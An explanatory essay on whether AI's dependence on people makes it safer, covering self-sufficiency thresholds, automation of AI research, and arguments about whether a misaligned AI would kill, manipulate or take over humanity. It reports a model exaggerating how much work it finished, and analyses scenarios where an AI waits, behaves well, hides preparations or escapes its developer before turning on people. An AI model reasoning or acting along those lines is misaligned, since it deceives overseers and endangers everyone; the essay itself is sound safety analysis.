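# AI's Dependence on People as a Safety Argument, and How Its Decline Has Been Tracked

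## What AI systems need from people

An AI system such as a chatbot or a coding assistant depends on the work of many people, most of whom don't know they contributed. People wrote the text it learned from, judged its early answers, wrote the software that trained it, and decided that it was worth building. Others keep the power on in the buildings where it runs. Some writers on AI safety argue that because AI needs something only people supply, it cannot become catastrophically dangerous, or is at least safer for now. Any argument of this form is called a dependence argument here, and "dependence" always means AI's dependence on people, not people's dependence on AI.

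Whether such an argument works depends on what people are needed for and whether machines could replace them. Needing people to write training data differs from needing them to repair cooling pumps. A company that employs people because they cost less than machines is in a different position from one that would stop operating immediately without them.

### One model, from text to data centre

In September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published its account of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. They are the same model, but Fable has extra safeguards for general use and Mythos has looser ones for vetted users. Version 5.2 followed in November, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Anthropic's description of the training had not meaningfully changed. The 5.1 model can therefore serve as an example of how a frontier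 model, one of the most capable of its time, is made at the end of 2026.

AI systems first need text that people have written. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the model was trained on public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data (data produced by other models). Anthropic has published more detail about a sibling model, Claude Opus 5, because the European Union's AI Act requires developers to summarize their training content. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one) and more than a billion images. Anthropic gathered them with its own web crawler and from existing web archives, code repositories, licensed collections and physical texts that it acquired. It also used chats from users who allow this, and data from its employees' use of unreleased models. Apart from the synthetic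 data and any machine-written text on the web, all of this started with a person writing, drawing or photographing something. Anthropic does not say how much of the data is synthetic. Such omissions are fairly typical. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a review of 80 such summaries by the Irish research group AIAL, lists vagueness and incompleteness among their problems.

In the next stage, pretraining, a program runs the model over this text and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts the next token well. People supply the program, choose its settings and step in when a run goes wrong, but nobody supervises the individual adjustments.

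A newly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so further training rewards better answers over worse ones. Somebody or something has to judge which answers are better. Anthropic engages workers through data-work platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety, and deliberately attack the model to find failures. It also trains the model towards a written statement of values, which it calls Claude's constitution.

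Researchers and engineers write and repair the code for AI systems, with a great deal of help from earlier models. Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5.1 extensively in their daily work before its release and concluded that it was not close to replacing them, especially senior staff. Much of what people still contributed was checking the model's work. Staff saw it state guesses as facts when it could have quickly checked them, exaggerate how much it had finished, ignore key instructions, and keep trying things that were not working.

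People also decided what to try next. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, tested Mythos 5.1 before release and found it strongest on tasks with a clear running score, such as a contest to train a small language model quickly. It did worse than experts at open-ended research and conceptual argument. METR attributes this to the feedback in real AI research, which is often sparse and expensive. When it is, researchers have to rely on foresight and what they call judgement or taste.

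Finally, the model runs on chips in a data centre, which people keep powered, cooled and in repair. The data centre also depends on the people who run power plants, chip factories and mines. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between METR researcher Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people to sustain it. She says she would like someone to map the whole chain and count them.

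### Three distinctions

AI systems need some human inputs during training and others while they are running. If everyone whose writing was used to train Mythos 5.1 stopped writing tomorrow, the model would answer questions exactly as before, though its knowledge would stay fixed at June 2026. Losing those writers would hurt the next model but would not prevent any harm the existing one can do. If the data centre's technicians stopped work, the model would stop running once enough parts had failed.

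A dependence on people is strict if output falls to zero without them. Harvesting is a strict case, because a combine harvester multiplies what a farmer can do but brings in nothing without one. In many other jobs, people are only cheaper or better than the alternative. Lee describes factories where a simple robot, bolted to the floor, does 90% of a task and a person carries the parts to it. A walking robot might be able to carry them, but it would cost more and break down more often, so the company hires the person.

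Cost can make this distinction less clear. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for models that could substitute for all its research scientists and engineers "at competitive costs (within a factor of five)". A model that did all their work at ten times their cost would not meet that threshold, but the company would no longer strictly depend on them. A claim of strict dependence also needs to specify a time period. Lee imagines every employee of the chip industry vanishing while the machines and textbooks remain, and thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories because so much of the knowledge is unwritten. Output would be zero for years and then recover.

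Dependence on people can also differ between a single model or company and AI systems as a whole. If a developer trains a new model entirely on text that an older model produced, the new model needs no human writers of its own, but the older one learned from human writing, so AI models as a group still depended on it. Similarly, if a company's research continues after its last researcher leaves, that research no longer needs people, but the AI population still needs the crews who keep the electricity grid running.

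### Self-sufficient AI

For a whole AI population, the far end of the scale is self-sufficient AI. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, defines this as a set of AI systems together with the chips, power, and factories that sustain them, and the robots that build and maintain all of it. The set is self-sufficient if the AIs could keep copying themselves indefinitely after every human had died.

Cotra, who published the essay in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, describes what this would take on hardware like today's. Just to keep running, the AI systems would have to operate large numbers of robots that repair and eventually replace the power supply, the buildings and the chips. They could multiply at first by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same machines. Once they had exhausted those gains, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into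 silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and construct new power sources and buildings to house the chips. Over longer periods, they would have to find substitutes for materials that ran short and protect themselves against events like geomagnetic storms.

Ability alone does not meet the definition. If AI could run power plants through robots, but people still did that work and the robots did not exist, the AI population would not be self-sufficient. Cotra considers this an advantage of her milestone because she expects companies to automate AI production soon after they can. Someone who expects a long delay has a substantive disagreement with her. She also expects a period when nobody could tell whether AI had reached the milestone. Robots would be in most places, people would still do odd jobs in some, and it would be unclear how replaceable those people were.

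Cotra suspects that milestones short of full self-sufficiency will matter more for policy. These concern how many people a given AI population needs, and whether they must be specialists or could be anyone willing to follow instructions. In the debate with Lee, she imagines a thousand unskilled workers who wear head-mounted cameras and take directions from an AI through earpieces. Lee thinks such a society could come a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but that it would need tens of millions of people, because the awkward last 1% of each job has to be done in so many places at once. Cotra thinks full self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty years.

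### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

AI systems are either self-sufficient or not, so to measure progress toward self-sufficiency, Cotra proposes a thought experiment in another essay for Planned Obsolescence: how far would output fall in one sector of the economy if all human work there were forbidden? She writes that in every major sector, the answer has always been 100%. Modern farms have far more machinery than medieval ones, but without people the machinery would stop and everyone would still starve.

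She identifies three thresholds. At adequacy, the AIs can produce something on their own, however little, so removing the people reduces output by less than 100% for the first time, and strict dependence ends. At parity, removing the AIs reduces output more than removing the people does. At supremacy, removing the people raises output.

A hypothetical team of twenty researchers illustrates the thresholds. They work with many AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step work such as writing and running code. The team's output is the number of sound experiments it completes in a month. Without any AI, the researchers would complete 40, and this baseline stays the same as the agents improve.

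| Stage | Together | People alone | AIs alone | Loss if the people go | Loss if the AIs go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 100 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 60% |
| Adequacy | 125 | 40 | 5 | 96% | 68% |
| Past parity | 200 | 40 | 50 | 75% | 80% |
| Nearly independent | 400 | 40 | 320 | 20% | 90% |
| Supremacy | 1,000 | 40 | 1,050 | a gain of 5% | 96% |

At the start, the agents more than double the team's output, but without researchers they get stuck and finish nothing. At adequacy, they finish five experiments a month by themselves, which is too few for a sensible manager to accept. By the third row, the agents alone produce more than the researchers alone, but the researchers are still better at some parts of the job, and output would fall by three quarters without them. In the last row, waiting for meetings and approvals reduces output by 50 experiments a month.

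The two losses in a row need not add up to 100%, and in the first row they add up to 160%. Let T be the joint output, P the output of people alone and M the output of machines alone. Removing the people loses (T − M)/T, removing the machines loses (T − P)/T, and the sum is 2 − (P + M)/T. The sum is 100% only when P + M = T, meaning people and machines work side by side and neither helps the other. Usually they do help each other, so T is larger than P + M. The extra output disappears whichever of them is removed, so both losses include it. The losses also add up to more than 100% in Cotra's farming example, where giving up tractors and other machinery would probably cut yields by well over 90% and removing the farmers would cut them by 100%. When people get in the way, as in the last row, the sum is below 100%.

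Figures on how much AI speeds up research are little help in judging whether research still needs people. Mowshowitz cites a METR estimate that AI accelerates research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. If that is right, removing the AI would reduce the pace by a little under half (1 − 1/1.9, or 47%), but removing the staff could still reduce it by anything up to 100%. Examples of individual achievements have the same limitation. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the new model helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. The engineers therefore needed the model, but the example does not show whether the model could have completed the migrations without them.

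Cotra uses the same test to define full automation of AI research. The leading AI company's research is fully automated if firing its entire technical staff would slow its progress on the relevant benchmarks by less than 25%, a threshold she calls "pretty arbitrary". The invented team meets this condition in the fourth row, somewhat past parity, when people still contribute a fifth of the output, so "full" automation in this sense does not mean that people have become useless.

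Cotra points out that no company would hand its research over to AIs when they could only just manage it, so AI research may reach adequacy without anyone noticing. When she wrote, she thought it had probably not done so yet, and that agents left to themselves would stall within weeks, but she would not have been shocked to learn otherwise.

She applies the thresholds separately to AI research and to AI production, meaning the chips, factories, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI. The separation matters because a laboratory could lose its whole technical staff and barely slow down, yet still depend as heavily as ever on miners and electricians.

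### Oversight and incapacity

People can go on supervising work that no longer needs them. Cotra notes that in chess, a person paired with a computer can still draw against a computer alone, if the person defers to the machine on every move. Similarly, a company past supremacy might still require a manager to sign off on every experiment. It could have excellent reasons to, since the removal test measures only how much work gets done, not whether anyone wanted it. But whoever runs the system can end that oversight with one decision, and cannot end the system's need for electricity that way.

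AI systems can also depend on people who have no oversight of them. The people whose web pages were used to train Mythos 5.1, for example, supplied something essential but have no say in what the model does. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and stay in control while still depending on people for key physical tasks.

An AI may be unable to do a particular harm because it is not skilled enough, rather than because it depends on people. A simple check is to imagine giving it a willing and competent human partner. If the AI could then do the harm, it depended on people, and if not, it lacks the ability. Anthropic found something close to each case when it tested Mythos 5.1. In cybersecurity, the company places the model in a tier where AI still needs human input to complete large-scale operations, and a human attacker could provide that input. In biology, specialists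 who worked with the model reported that it did not supply ideas they lacked, and Anthropic concluded that it could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon.

AI systems often depend on people because they can't do the work themselves. METR (2026) is uncertain but thinks it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 can fully automate AI research, and Anthropic needs researchers as long as its models can't. But AI can still depend on people after it has learned to do what they do. A better model can have a new ability on the day of its release, but AI will still need power-plant crews until somebody has built and installed the machines that replace them.

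## The argument that AI would not destroy people it needs

An AI that would stop running soon after the last power-plant crew died has a reason to keep that crew alive. This may be the most intuitive of the dependence arguments. It concerns one outcome only, in which an AI with aims of its own kills everyone. In steps, it runs as follows:

1. The AI has long-term goals and has to keep running to achieve them.
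2. To keep running, it needs a working supply chain for electricity, chips and repairs.
3. Only people can run that supply chain.
4. So killing everyone would defeat the AI's goals, and an AI that understands this will not do it.

The argument is that an AI would choose not to destroy people it needs, even if it could. This assumes the AI is competent enough to know whether it needs them. An AI that wrongly believed it could run a chip factory alone might kill the engineers and discover the mistake too late.

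### From Erewhon to AI Impacts

The idea is older than computers. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, published anonymously in 1872, a traveller finds a country that has destroyed most of its machinery, and he translates the "Book of the Machines", the treatise that persuaded its people to do so. Its writer fears machines because they are developing much faster than animals or plants ever did. He considers the objection that machines cannot reproduce because people have to build them. He answers that red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. He grants that machines have only "the germ of a true reproductive system" so far, but notes that they only recently acquired the beginnings of a mouth and a stomach, and he thinks reproduction might advance just as far.

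He then suggests that if machines need people to build, feed and repair them, they might treat people much as farmers treat useful animals. They would rule "with a rod of iron" but would not eat their subjects, and people would have nothing to worry about while they remained "in any way profitable to the machines". The writer of the treatise wants nothing to do with anyone who finds this reassuring, and would rather stop the machines while people still can.

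Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers, writing in the magazine Noema in 2023, were more optimistic about this dependence. They compared AI's need for people to people's need for oxygen-producing plants. A superintelligence, meaning an AI better than people at almost any mental task, would presumably recognise this need and try to preserve humanity. They therefore expected mutualism, in which both sides benefit, rather than competition. They accepted that a superintelligence might decide people were superfluous if mining, shipping, chip-making, power plants and data-centre construction all ran automatically. But they thought such automation was a long way off, partly because robotics was advancing much more slowly than AI.

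The comparison with plants offers limited reassurance, because people depend on plants and have still cleared much forest to make room for the few species they find most useful. Similarly, an AI that needs a supply chain has a reason to preserve the workers in it and whoever feeds and trains them, but need alone gives it no reason to preserve anyone else or to leave the workers free. If Cotra is right that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people, the workers themselves are roughly 1% of humanity or less.

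Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts makes a narrower claim in *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (2023), where TAI stands for transformative AI. He was responding to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everybody on Earth suddenly falling over dead. Heninger replies that if this happened in a society like today's, the AI would lose as well, so he regards killing everyone under these conditions as potential murder-suicide. Nobody would run the power grid or replace broken parts. Chips wear out within several years, and only a few companies, scattered around the world, handle each step of making new ones. Their engineers pass on much of their unwritten knowledge through apprenticeship, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

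Heninger accepts that a sufficiently capable AI might work out how to do all this by itself, but argues that it could not be confident without trying. Robots with hands as good as human ones would help a lot but would not guarantee success, because most people have good hands and still find skilled trades hard to learn. An AI that killed everyone first would be risking its future on skills it had never tested.

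How much this should deter an AI depends on what it expects to happen if it doesn't attack. Suppose it estimates that it has a chance p of surviving without people if it attacks now, and a chance q of still existing with its goals intact if it doesn't. If it cares about nothing else, attacking is the better choice only if p is greater than q. Heninger's argument is strong if q is close to 1, because any serious doubt about chip-making would then be enough to deter the AI. But developers often retrain and replace their models, sometimes within months, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5.1. A model that wanted something its successors would not want might put q at a few per cent, and even a poor chance of surviving alone would be higher. It would probably have better options than mass murder, such as trying to copy itself somewhere else, but the risk of failure doesn't rule out an attack by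 an AI that expects to be retrained or replaced anyway.

### An AI that does not mind dying

The first premise is that the AI has long-term goals, and an AI without them might not care whether it survives. Heninger replies that such an AI would also have less reason to kill anyone. The usual argument that an AI would turn on people relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will want many of the same means, such as staying in operation and controlling resources. An AI that only wants to finish today's task has little use for the world's resources.

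This is a fair reply to the usual case, but disaster could happen in other ways. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad paths that worry experts: people losing control of extremely powerful AI, and people using it as a weapon. On the second path, a person sets the aims, and that person may not care what happens to the data centres afterwards.

Some long-term goals also do not require anyone to survive to work on them. An AI that wanted no person ever to suffer again could consider this permanently achieved once everyone was dead, even if the AI stopped running the next day. The first premise must therefore assume that the AI has a goal that takes continuing work, which is a stronger assumption than that it has a goal about the distant future. Heninger himself notes that murder-suicide happens among people and thinks the possibility deserves some consideration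 for AI too.

A 2025 study by RAND, an American policy research organisation, suggests a practical reason why dependence on people could still frustrate an AI like this. The physical scientist Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study and worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team examined only whether an AI could cause human extinction, not whether it would try. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed.

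They tried to refute this hypothesis with three scenarios: nuclear war, engineered pathogens, and the release of greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide. They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction through nuclear war, but they could not rule out extinction through pathogens. They judged the gases a true extinction threat and a potential refutation of the hypothesis, although it was unclear to them how AI would be instrumental in that threat.

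The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the four things that, according to the report, an AI would need in any of these scenarios:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- the ability to integrate with key cyber-physical systems, meaning machinery under computer control
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into acting for it, and to avoid detection

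Vermeer writes that an AI lacking any of the four would fail. The third is on the list because killing the last survivors would take so long. Even a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer says a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Some communities would isolate themselves during such a pandemic, and the AI would have to find them. Meanwhile, the people who maintain its power supply would be dying too, and the RAND team thought the infrastructure would almost certainly shut down.

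This version of the argument is stronger than Heninger's in one respect, because it does not require the AI to value its own future. An AI willing to die would still die before it had killed everyone. But this protects people only from the last stage of extinction. An attack that killed 99.99% of humanity would count as a failure by RAND's standard, because some people would survive.

The third condition, running without maintainers, also looks less necessary in the greenhouse-gas scenario than in the others. The Sociable's summary gives that scenario three minimum requirements of its own: large-scale manufacturing, concealment and the intention to cause extinction. The third condition is absent, which makes sense because such gases remain in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, so the harm would continue even if the AI stopped running.

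### Workers who go on cooperating

Even if only people can run the supply chain, they might run it for an AI that means them harm. Heninger considers an AI that enslaves the necessary workers, or persuades them perfectly, until it has learned their skills. He thinks this is possible but significantly harder than winning over a small group of the AI's choosing, because the necessary workers live all over the world and may not share an ideology.

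An AI that had already killed part of the population would have serious difficulty getting the rest to go back to work, but an AI that had done nothing openly hostile would have much less. Miners, electricians and chip engineers already keep the supply chain running for wages, and few of them know or ask which model will run on a particular chip. The AI would only have to avoid giving them a reason to stop.

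Richards and colleagues also consider an AI that manipulates people into building power plants or deploying weapons for it. They recommend working on the manipulation that already exists, much as organisations train staff and write software to resist phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). They think guessing at a superintelligence's tactics may be interesting but gives regulators nothing concrete to do. Better defences against fraud are worth having, but they would do little to stop an AI that orders a power plant through a genuine construction contract without disclosing what it plans to do with it.

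According to Cotra, one way AIs could become self-sufficient is by manipulating or coercing some people into building what they need, perhaps in secret. The misaligned AI (one with goals its developers did not intend) does this in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. The workers would be helping to make themselves unnecessary, but they would not have to be unusually gullible. People have often been paid to install machines that later replaced them.

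### Machines that bypass today's industry

The second premise is true of the chips and data centres that exist now, but an AI might find something else to run on. The most extreme proposal is nanotechnology, meaning microscopic robots that build copies of themselves with atomic precision. The essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* explains why Yudkowsky's picture of AI risk relies on it so heavily. An AI with this technology could secretly build a replacement for human industry within weeks, including better computing hardware than chips. It could then kill everyone without losing anything it needed.

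Heninger assumes "something like our current society", which excludes a society that secretly contains such machines. So he and Yudkowsky could agree completely about how a rational AI behaves and still disagree about the danger. Much of their disagreement is about whether such machines are possible and how quickly an AI could secretly develop them.

*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* points out that many people consider superintelligence and nanotechnology each unlikely, and even less likely together. Adding nanotechnology may not make the scenario much less likely, though, because a superintelligence would presumably be good at inventing things. Microscopic machinery can also copy itself from common materials, as bacteria do. Cotra imagines AIs eventually running inside something similar that replicates within hours, but only after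 a long period of growth and invention.

Shahin Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, objects to the speed of such scenarios. Kaveh, a physicist and science-fiction writer, thinks AI safety writers sometimes treat the physical world as a chessboard, where the better player is sure to win even if an observer can't say how. But moving enough material to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, however clever the planner is. The objection is convincing against scenarios that last days or weeks, but weaker against an AI that is prepared to take years.

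A less exotic way around the second premise is for the AI to need less. A commenter on Heninger's essay complained that he had missed obvious partial mitigations because he had not tried to solve the problems from the AI's side. Instead of keeping every data centre going, an AI might run a few copies of itself for years on a small share of the existing chips, with spare parts from warehouses and electricity from solar panels, while robots learned to do the rest of the work.

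This could work only if the new factories started producing chips before too many of the existing chips failed. An AI with a limited number of robots would have to restart chip-making much faster than the decades Lee thought people might need without the industry's employees, or make its chips last much longer than normal. It might manage one or the other, but it would be taking the kind of untested gamble that Heninger describes.

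### Waiting until the need ends

An AI could also avoid the gamble by waiting. Meanwhile, it could cooperate, do useful work and help people automate chip factories and power plants. Once machines could run the whole chain, the third premise would be false and the conclusion would no longer follow. *AI 2027* has an ending like this. In Kaveh's summary, the AI kills everyone in 2030 because people are by then in the way of its build-out.

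Heninger answers that people would notice the preparations. To be sure of surviving without people, an AI would first have to test its skills. He thinks it is much easier to tell whether a superintelligent AI is manufacturing semiconductors or maintaining its own electricity grid than whether it is lying about its aims. Aims exist only inside the system, but people can see a large chip factory and its deliveries. Kaveh also argues that an AI could not prepare a coordinated global attack without being detected.

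*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes a scenario without nanotechnology in which an AI takes over one country behind human figureheads and builds a robot industry there, partly underground. Its guess is that this might take about a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty. The essay also says that other countries would attack if they discovered the project, and that the industry would have to grow to a size comparable to the whole world economy. It says that "Hiding it could be difficult", which seems to understate the problem.

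Visibility is a good answer to secret rehearsal, but it is much less effective if the rehearsal is public and people want it to succeed. Chip makers and power companies would be glad to automate more of their work. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption inside the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI could do the work. The industry has few consumer-protection rules and a culture that favours new technology, and AI companies could take over any part of the supply chain that was slow to automate.

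In that case everyone could watch AI learn to run a chip factory, and the company's shares would probably rise. This would reveal nothing more about the AI's aims, because an AI waiting for a chance to act against people would do the same work as one that was merely useful. Heninger notices a version of this problem. People might ask an AI to test whether it could recreate itself, which he calls "an obviously dangerous request". The danger would be less obvious if the request came as a long series of automation projects that each saved money.

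Richards and colleagues are more hopeful because they think each major step towards a fully automated economy would give people a natural point to intervene. These steps require money, construction and usually permission, so people would have many chances to stop. But they would have little reason to stop if the AI had behaved well for years. Seeing the steps happen would help more if people had decided in advance which ones they would not allow.

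A small mathematical model makes the difference between attacking early and waiting easier to see. Janne M. Korhonen published it in September 2026 under the title *KILL ALL HUMANS...and then what?*. It tracks three quantities: human industry H, machine industry that can run without people M, and working computing capacity C. They change according to three equations:

dH/dt = r_H · H · (1 − H) − D(M) · H

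dM/dt = r_M · C · S(H, M) · (1 − M) − δ · M

dC/dt = r_C · (S(H, M) − C)

In the first equation, human industry recovers at a rate set by r_H, while the AI damages it at a rate D. In the second, the AI builds machine industry at a rate set by r_M, and a share δ of it wears out. Building requires both computing capacity and S, the industrial support available from people or machines. Machines contribute little to S until M nears a threshold, around which their contribution rises steeply. In the third equation, computing capacity follows S up or down.

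If the AI attacks immediately with constant strength D, human industry settles at 1 − D/r_H, the value found by setting the first equation to zero. When D is half of r_H, the rate at which people can recover, human industry settles at half its capacity. When D equals or exceeds r_H, human industry falls towards zero. If machine industry is still far below its threshold, S then falls too, followed by computing capacity, and machine industry wears out with nothing to rebuild it. Korhonen calls this outcome joint collapse, and it is the model's version of Heninger's murder-suicide.

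The model also has a setting called strategic delay, which holds D down until machine industry is mature. During the delay, human industry stays near full capacity and supports the construction of its replacement. With full support, M rises towards r_M/(r_M + δ), which is 0.8 if the AI can build four times as fast as things wear out. The AI can eventually destroy human industry and keep running if the threshold is well below this limit. If the threshold is well above it, machines wear out too quickly for the AI ever to become independent.

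Korhonen describes the parameter values as illustrative and says that the model is not a forecast. The model leaves out much of what would make waiting risky for a real AI, including people becoming suspicious, developers retraining the AI, and a rival AI acting first. Delay therefore has almost no downside for the AI in the model, and the waiting objection is strongest when delay has none.

In practice, an AI may not be able to wait until it no longer needs people. A model that its developer replaces within months cannot wait ten years for robots to take over the power plants. For a plan to last that long, either the model would have to survive outside its developer's control, or its successors would have to share its aims despite several rounds of training meant to give them different ones. That could happen if the training had the same flaw each time. But anyone who objects that an AI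 could wait has to explain how its aims would last, as well as why it would be patient.

### Extinction and takeover

An AI can also take power without killing everyone, and the argument does little to rule that out. An AI in the position Cotra describes, in control of the world but reliant on human labour, could kill those who resisted as long as enough workers remained.

RAND deliberately set such outcomes aside. Vermeer says his team was interested only in the complete loss of the species, not in a global catastrophe or the collapse of society. Critics of the study have objected that people who seize power seldom do it by killing everyone in the territory they want. In May 1940, the Dutch army surrendered after five days of fighting and a bombing raid on Rotterdam that killed around a thousand of the country's roughly nine million inhabitants. Dutch workers continued to do most of the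 country's work, so the occupiers did not have to do it themselves.

The comparison has limits, since Germany had soldiers to occupy the country and an AI would need robots or human followers. But it shows that an attacker may need to kill far fewer people to take control than to cause extinction. The difficulty of reaching every isolated village, which is so important in RAND's analysis, doesn't affect who governs the cities. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* makes a similar distinction, arguing that an AI needs an industry independent of people only if it wants to rule a world without them. Without one, according to the essay, it could still enslave people, or kill everyone and itself.

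A takeover would also make AI's remaining dependence on people less of a protection for them. While people are in charge, the years before AI can manage alone give them time to test systems, refuse some kinds of automation or switch systems off. After a takeover, the AI would decide how to use those years, and it could order people to build the machines that would replace them, with little need to rush. For this reason, Cotra warns against waiting for an obviously self-sufficient AI population before adopting measures to align and control AI.

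### How much time the argument buys

The argument still limits when an AI could rationally try to kill everyone. If its goals depend on its survival, it understands its own needs, and it does not expect to lose everything anyway, it should not make the attempt before it can manage its own production. The reader who criticised Heninger's essay accepted this much, writing that an AI seeking power would obviously need the Earth to remain hospitable to people for more than zero days, and that the interesting question was how many more.

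Estimates of when AI could sustain itself without people differ enough to change the argument's conclusion. Axios reported in September 2026 that AI researchers had publicly acknowledged a non-zero chance that AI would kill off humanity within the next decade. If self-sufficient AI arrives within ten years, as Cotra expects, AI's dependence on people might rule this out for only part of that decade. If it takes fifty years, as Lee estimates, an AI that wanted to survive would have to wait until the 2070s, which rules it out for the whole decade.

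An AI's good behaviour while it still needs people would be poor evidence of how it would behave afterwards. An AI that values people and one that only needs them for now both have reason to keep power-plant crews alive, so they might treat the crews the same way until the crews are no longer needed.

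## The arguments that human involvement limits AI's speed and gives people leverage

An AI with no aims of its own could still contribute to a catastrophe. It might improve faster than anyone could test or regulate it, or it might let a small group rule without needing anyone else's consent. Two dependence arguments address these dangers. The pace argument is that AI development cannot go faster than people can do the steps that still need them. The leverage argument is that employers, states and armies have to take some account of the people whose work they need. Neither argument depends on an AI's aims, so both apply even to an AI that is patient or does not mind dying.

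### How fast work can go when part of it needs people

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and 10 of those days are work that only people can do. If AI does the rest five times as fast, the other 90 days shrink to 18, and the project takes 28 days, about 3.6 times as fast as before. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 10 days, so it can never be more than ten times as fast.

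In general, let h be the share of the original time that goes on work people still do at their old speed, and let s be the speed-up on everything else. Then:

overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

As s grows without limit, the speed-up approaches 1/h.

| Share still done by people (h) | Rest 5 times as fast | Rest 50 times as fast | Rest instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 3.6 | 8.5 | 10 |
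| 1% | 4.8 | 34 | 100 |

In 1967, the computer scientist Gene Amdahl described how much a computer gains from splitting up a calculation when some steps have to run one after another. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies this idea, known as Amdahl's law, to work with AI, treating the unfamiliar part of a task as the part that stays with people. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) gives an example from chip design. If writing a candidate design takes a fifth of the total time, doing it 20 times as fast makes the whole process only about 1.2 times as fast.

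The pace argument needs two more premises to get from the formula to a conclusion about safety. The first is that the danger comes from speed, which would leave people too little time to notice and fix problems, and the second is that h will stay reasonably large. The argument also applies only to future systems, since slow research doesn't restrain a model that already exists.

### When the human share shrinks

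The ceiling of ten holds only while h stays at 10%. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026), of the research organisation GovAI, models what happens if AI progress itself keeps reducing h, to find out whether progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of researchers and chips.

In this model, the share of research tasks that only people can do never reaches zero, but progress can still accelerate because each improvement in AI raises the limit those tasks place on its speed. For the acceleration to continue, AI has to take over new tasks quickly enough, and each chip has to do more work on the tasks AI has already taken over. If only the chips' output improves, the remaining human tasks eventually limit progress, as the pace argument predicts.

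Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate how fast the human share of the work shrinks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The best models' time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates from the mix of task lengths in METR's test set that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. If people did 10% of the work, two doublings, or about nine months, would cut their share to 1.6% and raise the ceiling on the speedup from 10 times to more than 60 times.

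That is probably too fast for research as a whole. The calculation measures a task's difficulty only by its length and counts a task as automated when AI succeeds half the time. If the last 10% of research is mostly the open-ended work on which Mythos 5.1 still trailed experts, longer time horizons on well-defined tasks may hardly reduce that share.

Tadepalli also ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, and progress became self-accelerating in 49% of them. In another 37%, the only obstacle was that AI's output per chip improved too slowly. In the remaining 14%, the human share shrank too slowly, and in half of those output per chip also improved too slowly. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, and the model leaves out the chips laboratories need for training and experiments. Still, if these inputs are roughly right, the need for human researchers is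 less likely to stop an acceleration than a shortage of AI labour.

### Working around the bottleneck

Amdahl's law also assumes that the proportions of the work stay the same, but teams change what they do when part of it becomes easier. A researcher who used to spend a week deciding which of ten experiments to run might now skip that decision and run all ten, because the code is easy to produce.

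Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and according to Fortune (2026), Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates how much more research these figures imply for each researcher.

He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that AI does not help with the other half. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, output could at most double, and so could the amount of code, because extra code would be useless without more of the other work. An eightfold increase in code therefore seems to rule out a strict bottleneck.

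Kwa then uses a standard economic model, the Cobb-Douglas function, in which plenty of one input partly makes up for a shortage of another. With β as the share of time that researchers used to spend coding, the formula is:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

When β is one half, eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. Kwa tried other assumptions about how well code substitutes for other work, and the result barely changed. If code is a poor substitute, researchers must have cut their coding time, leaving more time for other work. If it is a good substitute, they must be coding almost all day, so a smaller speed-up per hour would explain the eightfold increase. When he also allowed AI to speed up unimportant code more than important code, he got between 2.3 and 2.7. His central estimate is about 2.5.

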